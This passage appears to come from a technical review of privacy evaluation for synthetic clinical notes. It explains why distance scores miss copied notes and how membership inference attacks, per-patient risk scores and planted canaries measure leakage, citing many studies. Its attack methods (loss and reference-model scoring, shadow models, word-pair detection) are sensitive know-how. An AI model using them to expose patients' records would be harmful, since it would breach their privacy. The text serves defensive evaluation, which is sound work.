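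In *LusoClin*, Lopes and Félix (2026) used cosine similarity and Hausdorff distance to assess the privacy of 54,518 synthetic Portuguese notes, which they released publicly. They calculated both measures on a subset of 1,000 notes. If the full release contained ten copies of real notes, a random subset of that size would miss all ten about 83% of the time. Hausdorff distance is based on the largest nearest-neighbour distance, so one very unusual note could make it large even if every other note were a copy. The source notes were already anonymised, which reduces the potential harm, but a hospital using identifiable notes would need to check every synthetic note.

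### How ten copied notes can go unnoticed

Suppose a hospital generates 1,000 synthetic notes from 1,000 source notes and sets aside another 1,000 real notes for comparison. The distances from the synthetic notes to their nearest source notes are spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.40. The hospital then replaces ten of the synthetic notes with exact copies of source notes.

| Measure | No copies | Ten copies |
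|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.250 | 0.248 |
| Median distance | 0.250 | 0.248 |
| Fifth percentile of distance | 0.115 | 0.112 |
| Synthetic notes closer to a source note than a held-out one | 50% | 50.5% |
| Privacy loss | 0 | 0.005 |
| Smallest distance | 0.10 | 0 |

The fifth percentile is the distance that 5% of the notes fall below, so it reaches zero only when about 50 notes are copies. A hospital that reported any of the first five measures would probably release ten patients' complete notes.

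Counting the synthetic notes that fall within a very small distance of a real one is more informative than averaging the distances. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026), a study of synthetic tables, reports both an average and the share of synthetic records within 0.01 of a real one. Evaluators of clinical notes should make the same count for held-out notes and read the closest pairs themselves.

### Why distance is a poor measure of harm

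A distance score depends on how the software represents a note. With embeddings, a single identifying sentence may barely change the score. If the generator put Marian's fall from the organ loft into a long note about a man with diabetes, that note could score as far from every real one, but her congregation would still recognise the accident. The score may also leave out part of the text. By default, the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 cuts off text after 256 tokens, so the score would not reflect a passage copied into the end of a long discharge summary.

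Measures based on shared words have the opposite weakness. The phrases "slipped from the organ loft while changing a bulb" and "church musician fell from a gallery replacing a lamp" have nine words each. The longest sequence of words they share in order is "from" and "a", so their ROUGE-L score is 2/9, or 0.22. Taking 1 minus ROUGE-L as the privacy score gives 0.78, although both phrases could identify Marian. An exact copy of a stock phrase that identifies nobody gets a privacy score of 0.

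*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) instead compared texts by the facts they contained. A simulated attacker used three paraphrased facts about a person to find the best-matching record in a released dataset. A language model then judged how much of the person's original record could be inferred from that match. About 48% of the information could still be inferred when the synthetic text came from a model fine-tuned without differential privacy. The test used medical exam questions and chatbot conversations, not hospital notes. The 48% also includes facts that could match by coincidence, because the score does not subtract a held-out baseline.

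Distance can also exaggerate the privacy risk. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that real records are sometimes naturally close together, as normal chest X-ray reports are, so synthetic records often closely match real ones they weren't copied from.

A distance score also doesn't specify what the attacker knows, and comparing whole records may miss the worst case. In simulations on tables, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues found that the estimated membership risk fell, on average, as they compared more of each record (*A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, 2025).

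### Attacks on datasets that passed

The strongest evidence against distance scores comes from tabular data. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested three older types of generator on two census datasets and one from a bank. A synthetic dataset passed if the fifth percentile of its distances to the source records was at least as large as the fifth percentile for held-out records. A stricter version also required it to pass the same test for NNDR and to have no more exact matches with source records than the held-out data had.

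In seven of the nine combinations of generator and data, every synthetic dataset passed both versions. Yao and colleagues then ran a membership attack that learns how including one person changes a generator's output. For one combination, they attacked all 1,000 source records, and the AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54 of them, even though every dataset had passed. The average distance also showed no relationship with how well the attack worked.

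Distance tests can miss a leak of a single rare value. Only one person in the data had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. The value appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets generated from source data that included this person's record, and in none of those generated without it. Anyone who saw the value could therefore infer that the person was in the source data, and the attack's AUC was 0.94. The distance tests missed this because country was only one of 15 columns, and the synthetic records containing the value differed from the person's record in other columns. A rare phrase in a clinical note could cause the same problem.

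Diffusion models, a newer type of generator, also passed the distance test but leaked information about their source records. On most of their datasets, an attack that used only synthetic data identified more than 5% of 200 source records without wrongly flagging any of 200 others. Random scores would identify about 0.5%. Passing the distance test therefore does not prove privacy. The attackers had substantial resources, including other data from the same population and enough computing power to train many generators, so the results do not show what a casual reader could discover.

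Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, examined 12 companies that sold synthetic data tools and found that all of them used similarity checks or filters, and five did not offer differential privacy. They also constructed datasets that passed the checks but plainly exposed people. One was an exact copy of the held-out records. Another contained almost exact copies of every outlier in the source data, plus enough repeats of one harmless record to make the fifth-percentile distance look safe.

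They also showed that the checks can leak information to outsiders who can run them. An attacker adds a target's record to a synthetic dataset and sees whether the number of exact matches with the source data rises. If it does, the target was in the source data. This attack had an AUC of 1.00 against all five generators tested. A longer attack, which repeatedly queried both the generator and the checks, reconstructed 78% to 100% of the outliers in the source data. Training the generator with differential privacy did not prevent this, because the checks still used the unprotected records.

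These attacks would apply to a hospital that let users generate notes and see distance scores for text they had edited, but not to one that published a single set of notes and kept its distance checks internal.

### What a held-out comparison can reveal

Distance is more useful when evaluators compare how close synthetic notes are to source notes and to held-out notes. *Holdout-Based Empirical Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* presents this as a practical check for any generator. For each synthetic record, evaluators check whether the nearest real record is in the source group or the held-out group. If the groups are the same size and the generator has not overfitted, about half of the synthetic records should be closer to the source group. If 70% are, the generator has probably retained details of individual patients.

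The 50% figure applies only to groups of equal size. With 800 source notes and 200 held-out notes, about 80% of the synthetic notes would be closest to a source note by chance. The groups should also come from a random split by patient, for the same reasons as in a text search.

Fantino, Rondina and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data* that distance measures can detect serious overfitting. They tested four generators on three sets of tables, using 30 random splits of each. A generator called Mixup, which blends pairs of real records, had high-risk scores on the distance measures and was also the easiest to attack, with an AUC of up to 0.8. The other three had AUCs below 0.6. One of these, which covered only part of the range of the real data, also scored as risky on the distance measures even though the attacks on it mostly failed.

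Fantino and colleagues' result is more favourable than Yao and colleagues', but the two studies measured different things. Fantino and colleagues averaged the results of four attacks, at least two of which also used distance, so some agreement with the distance measures was likely. They also calculated each AUC across many people, which can hide a few who are at high risk. CTGAN, one of the generators that looked safe in their study, produced the "Holland-Netherlands" leak in Yao and colleagues' study.

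*Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* applied a similar comparison to text, testing whether the real social-work notes used as prompt examples were closer to the synthetic notes than other real notes were. The AUC was 0.53 with embeddings and 0.48 with a list of structured facts, so there was no clear sign of leakage. However, with only 127 example notes, the uncertainty is about ±0.05, so the test could have missed a small effect. The study describes the check as a screen for leaks, not a guarantee of privacy.

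Hospitals can use the comparison in the same way while developing a generator. It takes minutes or hours to run and doesn't require training any more models. A large difference between the groups is a good reason to stop and investigate. A few patients may be exposed even if most are safe, so evaluators should also check the most unusual notes separately, as Amin and colleagues did with embeddings.

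### What an expert panel recommends instead

Pilgram and colleagues asked a panel of experts to agree on how to measure privacy in synthetic data. They identified 20 specialists, mainly through the editorial board of a data privacy journal and the committee of a privacy conference, and 13 agreed to take part. The panel first reviewed a report on existing metrics. Between February and November 2024, members anonymously rated proposed recommendations from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then rated them again after seeing a summary of the group's ratings. The process ended after three rounds, when the ratings had stopped changing significantly.

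The panel counted a recommendation as agreed if the median rating was above 3 and the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point. Ten of the 11 final statements met this standard. One of them, with a median rating of 4, advises against using similarity alone to report privacy.

Pilgram and colleagues give three reasons why a synthetic record's distance from real records may not reflect its privacy risk. A synthetic record may resemble a real one that would be hard to link to anybody. It may be the nearest match for several people, which is a different risk from matching only one. It may also match the facts an attacker already knows but have the wrong sensitive details, such as a different diagnosis.

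The panel recommends measuring membership and attribute disclosure instead. Its other recommendations are:

- Decide which facts an attacker could plausibly know, and base the tests on those.
- Test every record instead of choosing a "vulnerable" group in advance.
- Test for membership only if it would tell the attacker something new. An attacker who already knows that every target has HIV does not learn a diagnosis by finding out who was in an HIV dataset.
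- If reporting F1 for a membership attack, compare it with the F1 from guessing, because F1 depends on the share of targets who are members.
- Count attribute disclosure only for people in the source data, and compare it with how well an attacker can infer the same facts about people outside it.
- Treat that difference as a problem only if the inferences are also accurate. An AUC of 0.9 for source patients and 0.6 for others is worrying, but 0.4 and 0.1 are both worse than guessing.
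- Do not rely on epsilon as a measure of disclosure unless it is close to zero. Run the same tests on differentially private data.
- When judging a generator, test several datasets it produces as well as the one intended for release.

The panel did not agree on a pass mark. It was uncertain about a proposed limit of 0.2 on the F1 score of membership attacks relative to guessing, so hospitals still have to decide how much risk to accept.

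The panel considered only tables. Pilgram and colleagues expect the general advice to apply to text but say that measuring the risk may require different methods. Some of those involved have commercial interests in the field. Khaled El Emam, the senior author and a panel member, owns shares in a company that bought his synthetic data business. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, a presentation of the results, Pilgram also promotes a laboratory spin-off that assesses the risks of synthetic data. But Yao and colleagues' experiments also support the panel's advice against similarity scores.

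The panel's advice still allows evaluators to use distance within a membership test. An attacker could guess that Marian's note was in the source data because a synthetic note is unusually close to it. Evaluators can make guesses in the same way for many source and held-out patients and count how often they are right. That count is more informative about the risk than the distance alone.

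## Testing whether an attacker can tell whose notes were used

Most published membership tests on clinical data target models trained on patient records, and few examine synthetic notes. A test's result also depends on how good the attack is, and an average over all patients can hide a few who are easy to identify.

### When membership is harmful

If all the source notes come from an HIV clinic, anyone who can prove that a patient's note was among them learns the patient's diagnosis, even if no synthetic note resembles that note. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which introduced this attack, warns of a similar risk for models trained on patients with one disease, and *A Multifaceted Benchmarking of Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Models* (2022) does so for structured synthetic records.

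*Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) makes the same point about cancer patients, in a case study of a model that analyses tissue images. It concludes that European data protection law makes the model's provider responsible for reducing the risk, although the EU's AI Act does not explicitly address membership inference.

In most tests, the attacker already has the patient's full note, and a note from an HIV clinic would reveal the diagnosis by itself. Finding out that the patient's notes were used would tell the attacker something new only if their copy left out the diagnosis, as a record of a broken wrist might. An attacker with only that record might still be able to tell. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that including a patient's past records in a model's training data changed its predictions for that patient's later records, even when the patient's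 health had changed. That study examined predictive models, so synthetic notes may not retain the same trace.

The test is useful even when revealing whose notes were used would do no harm. Any leak that depends on a patient's inclusion must make source patients distinguishable from held-out ones in some way, so a successful attack is a sign that other leaks are possible.

### The test as a game

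Researchers usually set out the test as a game between an evaluator and a simulated attacker:

1. The evaluator randomly divides the patients into a source group and a held-out group, and the developer builds the generator from the source group alone.
2. The evaluator tosses a coin to choose a group, then picks a patient from it at random.
3. The attacker receives that patient's record and whatever the hospital plans to release.
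4. The attacker guesses whether the patient was in the source group.
5. The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 4 for many patients and counts the correct and incorrect guesses.

The attacker's "advantage" is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack gives 1. Because half the candidates are members, the share of correct guesses is ½ × (1 + advantage), so an advantage of 0.07 means the attacker is right 53.5% of the time.

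A poor choice of non-members can inflate these figures. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), the AUC of one attack on a model trained on MIMIC-III notes rose from 0.66 to 0.81 when the non-members came from a different collection of notes.

### How an attacker scores a record

An attacker who can see a model's token probabilities can calculate its loss on the patient's note. For a note of N tokens, the loss is:

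L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the model's loss on a note, so the two measures rank notes identically. For example, a loss of 1.04 is a perplexity of 2.8. A low loss suggests that the note was in the training data. When Nemecek and colleagues attacked Llemr, the average loss was 1.96 for notes in the training data and 2.22 for other notes, but individual losses overlapped so much that the AUC was only 0.54.

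Loss also depends on how predictable a note is. Suppose the target model's loss is 1.2 for a routine X-ray report that was not in its training data and 2.5 for Marian's unusual note, which was. An attacker relying on loss alone would wrongly pick the X-ray report as the training note. A reference model, trained on similar text but not on the source notes, can correct for this. If its losses are 1.3 and 4.0, the attacker subtracts the target model's losses and gets 0.1 for the X-ray report and 1.5 for Marian's note. The larger difference suggests that Marian's note was in the training data.

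Attackers can also train shadow models, which imitate the target model. Because they choose the training records, they can study how the shadow models' responses differ between members and non-members. They then look for the same differences in the target model.

The attacker can't see any of these probabilities if the hospital publishes only synthetic notes. The attacker can instead measure how similar the patient's note is to the published ones, or train a new language model on the published notes and calculate its loss on the patient's note. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) used planted records to show that such attacks can succeed.

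### Early tests on clinical text

Melamud and Shivade (2019), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models*, proposed one of the first privacy scores for synthetic notes. They trained a generator on MIMIC-III discharge summaries, then trained it again with one note left out. For each word in that note, they compared the probabilities from the two versions, and they took the largest change as the note's risk:

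risk = largest value of |ln(probability with the note) − ln(probability without it)|

If including Marian's note raised the probability of "loft" after "organ" from 0.001 to 0.2, the word's log probability would rise by ln(200), or about 5.3.

Measuring the risk for each note requires another round of training, so Melamud and Shivade averaged it over a sample of 30 notes. The average was 11.7 for a generator trained on 1,280 notes and 4.9 for one trained on 59,396. With natural logarithms, a score of 4.9 means that including a note typically changed the probability of at least one of its words by a factor of about 130. Dropout, a training technique that reduces overfitting, lowered the scores to 6.6 and 3.7, but it also made the synthetic notes less useful for learning which medical terms are related.

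The largest changes usually came from rare words or unusual phrases, such as "cutdown", a surgical term that appeared in a single note, and "should", a misspelling of "shoulder". The score therefore measures how much one odd word affects the generator, not how easily an attacker could identify the patient. For five of the 30 notes from the larger collection, including the note made the most affected word less likely, not more, so random differences between training runs probably account for part of the score.

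In *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021) tested whether an attacker could tell which hospital notes a language model was trained on. They used mainly MIMIC-III and records from UMass Memorial, training on 70% of the patients and holding out the rest. Their simplest attack classified a passage as training data if the model's loss on it was below the average for the training data. Other attacks used the model's internal values.

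The most successful attack reached an advantage of about 0.07. It targeted GPT-2 and used gradients, the values that determine how training adjusts a model's weights. DistilBERT, the smallest model, leaked the least. Jagannatha and colleagues recommended aiming for an advantage below 0.01 in clinical work.

They also found that attacks worked better when they combined all of a patient's notes, and that patients with rarer combinations of diagnoses were usually more exposed. A single average would hide both patterns. The attacks targeted models rather than synthetic notes, but a hospital has reason to check the same groups before releasing either.

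### Synthetic notes used to train a classifier

Sarkar and colleagues tested whether an attacker could still tell whose notes were in the training data after the notes had been rewritten. They attacked a classifier that assigns the 50 most common diagnosis codes to MIMIC-III discharge summaries. The attacker enters a patient's note, receives a probability for each code, and uses a second classifier to judge from those probabilities whether the note was in the training data. This attack had an AUC of 0.79 against a classifier trained on de-identified real notes.

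For the synthetic version, they trained the classifier only on notes that GPT-3.5 had written from phrases in 4,033 real notes. They then gave the attacker real notes and asked which ones had supplied the phrases. The table shows the results for the later of two versions of GPT-3.5. F1 measures how well the classifier assigned codes to real test notes.

| Training notes | F1 | AUC of the attack |
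|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic, up to 1,000 phrases per note | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Synthetic, up to 500 phrases | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Synthetic, up to 250 phrases | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The synthetic notes were almost as useful as the real ones. The attack also worked almost as well with them, giving the attacker an advantage of between 0.32 and 0.35, compared with 0.37 with real notes. Using a quarter as many phrases lowered the AUC by only 0.02.

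This test gave the attacker a lot of help, because the researchers trained the second classifier on notes whose membership they had already revealed. A real attacker would need to build a shadow version of the whole process from similar notes. But the attack would be possible even if the hospital didn't publish a diagnosis classifier, since anyone who obtained the synthetic notes with their codes could train one.

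Sarkar and colleagues' results also suggest that adding more source notes doesn't always protect patients. In tests with real notes, doubling the training set from 4,033 to 8,066 raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.79. Melamud and Shivade found that risk fell as the collection grew, but they used a different kind of model and a different score.

### Notes generated from examples in a prompt

*Membership Disclosure Evaluation for Synthetic Clinical Text Generated by LLM*, a 2026 preprint, tests notes that a language model writes after receiving one, two or three real notes as examples. The attacker has only the synthetic notes and a candidate real note, and tries to tell whether the candidate appeared in a prompt. Each candidate gets three scores, which measure its similarity to the closest synthetic note, its average similarity to the three closest, and its similarity to the centre of the whole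 collection.

It reports the attack's F1, but adjusts it because an attacker can get a high F1 by calling everyone a member. If π is the share of candidates who are members, this strategy has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so its F1 is:

Fmax = 2π / (1 + π)

The adjusted score is:

M = (F1 − Fmax) / (1 − Fmax)

M is 0 if the attack does no better than calling everyone a member, and 1 if it is perfect. Suppose an attack has an F1 of 0.70. If half the candidates are members, Fmax is 0.67 and M is only 0.10. If one in ten is a member, Fmax is 0.18 and M is 0.63, so the same F1 indicates a much more serious leak.

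The attack was very successful when every prompt contained the same single example. With two or three fixed examples, M fell below conservative limits. When the examples changed from prompt to prompt, F1 was near chance and M was about zero or slightly negative, whether each prompt contained one, two or three examples. The preprint recommends changing the examples between prompts and advises against releasing notes generated from one fixed example.

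The difference arises because if a hospital generates 1,000 notes from one patient's record, that patient can influence all of them, whereas if it uses a different patient each time, each patient influences only one. However, using a different patient each time puts 1,000 patients' records into prompts instead of one. The model could still copy a few of them closely, as in the Madrid psychiatric reports, and an average score near chance could hide this. Evaluators should therefore check the closest synthetic match for every example note as well as the overall score.

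*Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* also rotated its examples, drawing them from a pool of 146 redacted social-work notes, and both of its membership AUCs were close to chance. The researchers had decided to investigate further if either AUC reached 0.55. A threshold like this can detect a leak that affects many people but could easily miss one that affects only a few.

### How an average can hide the patients at risk

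Suppose an attack identifies 1% of source patients perfectly and does no better than guessing for the rest. The AUC is then:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

Most evaluators would treat 0.505 as a good result. If the hospital used 20,000 patients' notes, 200 of those patients would be completely exposed.

The true positive rate at a very low false positive rate is more informative, because it measures the share of members an attacker can identify while mistaking few non-members for members. The table shows this rate for the example.

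| False positive rate | True positive rate | True positive rate from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1.10% | 0.1% |

The attack looks barely better than guessing at the loosest threshold, but at the strictest it identifies 11 times as many members as guessing would. Evaluators need a large held-out group to measure the attack's performance at strict thresholds. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they would expect only one false positive among 1,000 held-out patients, so they would need about 10,000 patients to expect ten.

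Nemecek and colleagues reported this measure for Llemr. At a false positive rate of 1%, the loss attack identified 146 of the 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the training data (1.46%). Guessing would have identified about 100. The result does not show which of the 146 were reliably identifiable and which the attack flagged by luck. To find out, researchers would have to train the model repeatedly, with and without each record.

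### Risk to individual patients

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, carried out this kind of repeated test. They attacked predictive models, such as those that detect disease in X-rays, and did not test synthetic text. Their seven datasets covered chest X-rays from two hospitals, mammograms, skin images, eye images, electrocardiograms and emergency department records.

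For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. Every record was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from the other 100 or so. They recorded each model's confidence, p, in the correct answer for that record and converted it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which makes the values closer to a bell curve. They then calculated an AUC for the individual record:

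AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation for models trained on the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those for the other models. Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose both standard deviations are 1. If including the record raises the average from 1 to 3, the AUC is 0.92. If it raises the average only to 1.1, the AUC is 0.53.

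Each patient's score was the highest AUC for any of their records, since an attacker needs to identify only one. Across the seven datasets, the usual average measures were close to chance, but a small group of patients had scores near 1. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle says that privacy has little meaning if it only works on average.

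Taking the highest score tends to give higher scores to patients with many records, because one of their records may score high by luck. With about 100 models on each side, the standard error for a record with no real leak is about 0.04. The highest score among ten such records would average about 0.56, so luck cannot explain scores of 0.95 or more.

Larger models exposed more patients. Knolle and colleagues trained four models of increasing capacity on the skin images and counted the patients with a score of at least 0.95. The smallest model had none, and the next three had one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in ten. The dataset doesn't identify patients, so they counted each image as a different person.

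Patients from small groups were often at greater risk. In the emergency department data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. Black patients were 31% more common. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset, although the models predicted only breast density.

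Some emergency patients still had high scores when the attacker knew only basic details, such as age, sex, symptoms and vital signs, instead of the complete record. A relative or colleague could plausibly know some of these details.

Knolle and colleagues also found that their usual average measure did not reveal the exposed patients, even at a false positive rate of 0.01%. They recommend reporting results for individual patients. In their first experiments, they split the data by record instead of by patient, which underestimated the risk to people with several similar records.

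Knolle and colleagues believe their attack would work on generative models with little or no modification, but they did not try it. The closest evidence about synthetic data comes from Yao and colleagues' study of tables, which also found a small group of people at high risk. To run the full test on clinical notes, a hospital might have to train 200 generators and produce a synthetic collection from each. Fewer runs would take less computing but leave each patient's score less certain.

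### How the share of members affects a positive result

In the membership game, half the candidates are members. A real attacker may start with a much longer list of people, most of whom were never in the source notes. If π is the share who are members, the chance that a positive result is correct is:

(TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

Suppose an attacker tries an attack on 10,000 people, and it flags 7% of members (the true positive rate, or TPR) and 1% of non-members (the false positive rate, or FPR).

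| Members among the 10,000 | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 350 | 50 | 88% |
| 100 | 7 | 99 | 7% |

The attack distinguishes members from non-members equally well in both cases. But when only one person in a hundred is a member, even a 1% error rate produces about as many false positives as true ones.

An attacker who already knows that a patient attended the HIV clinic may start with a high probability that her notes were used, but would learn little from confirming it. An attacker who knows only that she lives in the same city could learn much more, but would start with such a low probability that a positive result would usually be wrong.

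This should not reassure a hospital too much. If the false positive rate were 0.01% instead of 1%, 88% of positive results would be correct, even if only one in a hundred people tested were a member. An attacker might reach error rates this low for the most exposed patients in Knolle and colleagues' study. False positives can also do harm, since an employer may wrongly conclude that someone has HIV and treat them accordingly.

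Evaluators should report the attack's true and false positive rates, then calculate how often a positive result would be correct for several realistic values of π, the proportion of members among the records tested. A single figure based on equal numbers of members and non-members can make an attack look much more useful than it would be in practice.

### Why a failed attack proves little

With a random split, a clearly successful attack proves that information has leaked, but a failed one could have missed a leak that a different method, more data or more computing power would reveal.

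Mireshghallah and colleagues tested a stronger attack on ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on MIMIC-III notes. Earlier researchers, including Jagannatha and colleagues, had found little leakage from this type of model using attacks based only on its loss. Mireshghallah and colleagues added a reference model trained on medical papers and compared the two models' scores for each text. This raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.90. At a false positive rate of 10%, the share of training notes correctly identified rose from 15.6% to 79.2%. When they combined all of a patient's notes, the AUC was 0.92 with loss alone and 0.99 with the reference model. Both attacks were tested on the same model and notes, so the weaker results reflected the attack, not how much information ClinicalBERT retained.

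Attacks that use a reference model do not always give the best result. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) compared attacks on models fine-tuned on the same data. The table shows the share of members that some of these attacks identified in the medical dataset MedInstruct, at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Attack | Llama 3.2 3B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
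| Loss | 25.6% | 16.8% |
| Average probability of the least likely tokens | 41.2% | 17.6% |
| Comparison with slightly altered texts | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Comparison with a reference model fine-tuned on similar data | 14.2% | 41.4% |
| Word counts, without using the model | 1.0% | 0.2% |

An evaluator who only compared each text with altered versions of it would have concluded that neither model leaked. On Pythia, the attack that worked best on Llama identified fewer than half as many members as the best attack did, so a hospital can't choose an attack just because it worked best in someone else's study. The word-count attack, a blind baseline, did no better than guessing, which suggests that obvious differences between members and non-members did not cause the high scores.

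On another medical dataset, none of these five attacks identified more than 2.8% of members in either model. These low scores alone don't show whether the models retained less about those texts or the attacks were poorly suited to them.

Shadow-model attacks have the same limitation. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites work from 2022 showing that the standard version substantially underestimates leakage, and warns that its own evaluation may also underestimate it. It also notes that models trained on small hospital datasets often memorise more, so a reassuring result from a large general dataset may not apply to them.

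A hospital can check whether its attack can find a leak by deliberately creating one. Evaluators could overfit a second generator by fine-tuning it for far too many passes over the same source notes, keep its output private, and run the attack on that output. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the intended release is not evidence of privacy. If it succeeds there but fails on the intended release, that failure is some evidence of privacy, although a stronger attack might still find a smaller leak.

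## Planting test records to measure memorisation

Overfitting a spare generator tests whether an attack can find a leak. To measure how much the intended generator memorises, evaluators can plant artificial records, called canaries, among the source notes. They know what each canary contains and how often it appeared in the training data, which they rarely know for a real patient's details. But a generator can memorise a canary without leaving any trace of it in the synthetic notes, so a badly designed test can make synthetic notes that leak patient details look safe.

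### Separating memory from good guessing

If a generator completes "HIV, continues" with "antiretroviral therapy", it may have memorised Marian Holt's note, or it may only have learned how doctors treat HIV. A canary avoids this problem by including something random. Suppose the evaluators invent a patient called Tobias Wren and write that his locker number is 4831, a number they chose at random. Nothing in medicine or in the other notes makes 4831 more likely than 4832. If the generator consistently favours the planted numbers over the alternatives, it must have learned them from the canaries.

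A typical test has five steps:

1. Write several hundred canaries, each with its own random content.
2. Toss a coin for each canary to decide whether to plant it among the source notes or keep it as a control.
3. Train the generator in the same way as for the release.
4. Score every canary, planted or not, using either the generator or the synthetic notes.
5. Compare the scores of the two groups.

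The controls do the same job as held-out patients.

### Rank and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced canaries and a score called exposure. They take every version of the canary that they could have planted and rank them by the probability the model gives each one. The exposure of the planted version is:

exposure = log₂(number of possible versions) − log₂(rank)

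Tobias's locker number has 10,000 possible values. If the planted number, 4831, ranks first, its exposure is 13.3, the maximum. Its exposure is 8.0 if it ranks 40th and 1 if it ranks 5,000th. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker would need.

A model that has memorised nothing gives the planted version a random rank. Half the canaries would then have an exposure of 1 or more, and one in 128 would reach 7. In a test with 1,000 canaries, about eight would reach 7 by chance, so evaluators should report all the scores, not just the highest.

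In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a small collection of financial news. After training, the model ranked this number first among a billion possibilities, an exposure of about 30. Yet the model was unlikely to produce the sentence unprompted, because it gave 0, not 2, the highest probability as the first digit. High exposure therefore shows that a model has retained a secret, but the secret may still be unlikely to appear in its ordinary output.

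The number of repetitions needed for memorisation varied widely. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails, trained on roughly a billion word sequences. A canary planted 10,000 times among them reached an exposure of only 10, whereas a translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of sentences fully memorised a canary planted four times. Stopping training before a model overfits is not enough to prevent memorisation. When Carlini and colleagues trained a model on a small sample of news, exposure peaked when the model was best at predicting unseen text.

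### Detecting canaries in synthetic text

Calculating exposure requires the model's probabilities, not just its synthetic text. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus and colleagues measured how much harder it is to detect a canary from the text alone. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on 43,296 excerpts from film reviews and, separately, on 120,000 news articles. They generated as many synthetic texts as there were real ones.

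Each test used 1,000 canaries. The researchers planted about half of them, 12 times each, and kept the rest as controls. Some canaries were ordinary text from real reviews or articles that they had set aside. Others were unusual text from a language model, with a perplexity of about 250.

To attack the model, they used the probability it gave each canary. Their best attack on the synthetic text counted pairs of adjacent words. It estimates the probability that word b follows word a as:

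P(b after a) = (count of "a b" + 1) / (count of "a" + V)

V is the number of different words in the synthetic text. Adding 1 to the count of each word pair prevents a pair that never appears from reducing the probability of the whole canary to zero. Suppose a synthetic collection has 10,000 different words, and "organ" appears 20 times, four of them in "organ loft". The probability of "loft" after "organ" is 5/10,020, or about 0.0005. If "organ loft" never appeared, the probability would be 1/10,020, or about 0.0001. Four appearances therefore make any note containing the phrase look five times as probable.

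The attacker multiplies the probabilities of all the pairs in a canary, then divides by the average result for synthetic text from four reference models, only two of which were trained on the canary. This corrects for canaries whose wording is common anyway.

The table shows the AUC of the attack on the model and of two attacks on the text. The second text attack uses embeddings to measure how similar a canary is to the closest synthetic texts.

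| Canaries | Model | Text, word pairs | Text, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Film reviews, unusual | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| News, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| News, unusual | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The synthetic text alone revealed a good deal about which canaries (planted test records) the model had trained on. An evaluator who relied on embeddings would have missed most of this information.

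Access to the model helped the attacker much more with news than with film reviews. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack on the model identified 94% of the ordinary news canaries, while the attack using word pairs identified 5%. For the ordinary film review canaries, the figures were 15% and 10%.

Meeus and colleagues also measured the gap by varying how often they planted a canary. They had to plant it 8 to 16 times as often to make it as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model. This is a good reason for a hospital to keep its generator private, but clinical records can contain the extra repetitions. If clinicians paste the sentence about the organ loft into 16 of Marian's notes, the generator is trained on it as often as on a canary planted 16 times, although the surrounding text differs.

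The attack did not depend on long copied passages. In one test with 50-word canaries, an average of 29.6 word pairs from each planted canary appeared in the synthetic text, compared with 28.0 for the controls. For eight-word sequences, the average was 0.1 for both groups, so a search for copied sequences of 11 or more words would have found almost nothing.

The attack assumes that the attacker has the rest of the private data, knows how the developer trained the model and can train similar ones. This is reasonable for a hospital testing its own generator, but few outsiders would know as much. The word-pair attack became more accurate when Meeus and colleagues generated more text, so a test on 10,000 notes may underestimate the risk of releasing 100,000.

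### Why strange canaries can give false reassurance

Meeus and colleagues found that strange canaries, such as strings of random words, are the wrong choice for testing synthetic text. Evaluators usually use them to test models because models memorise them most distinctly. As Meeus and colleagues made the canaries stranger, the attack on the model kept improving, but the attack on the synthetic text eventually fell to about the level of guessing.

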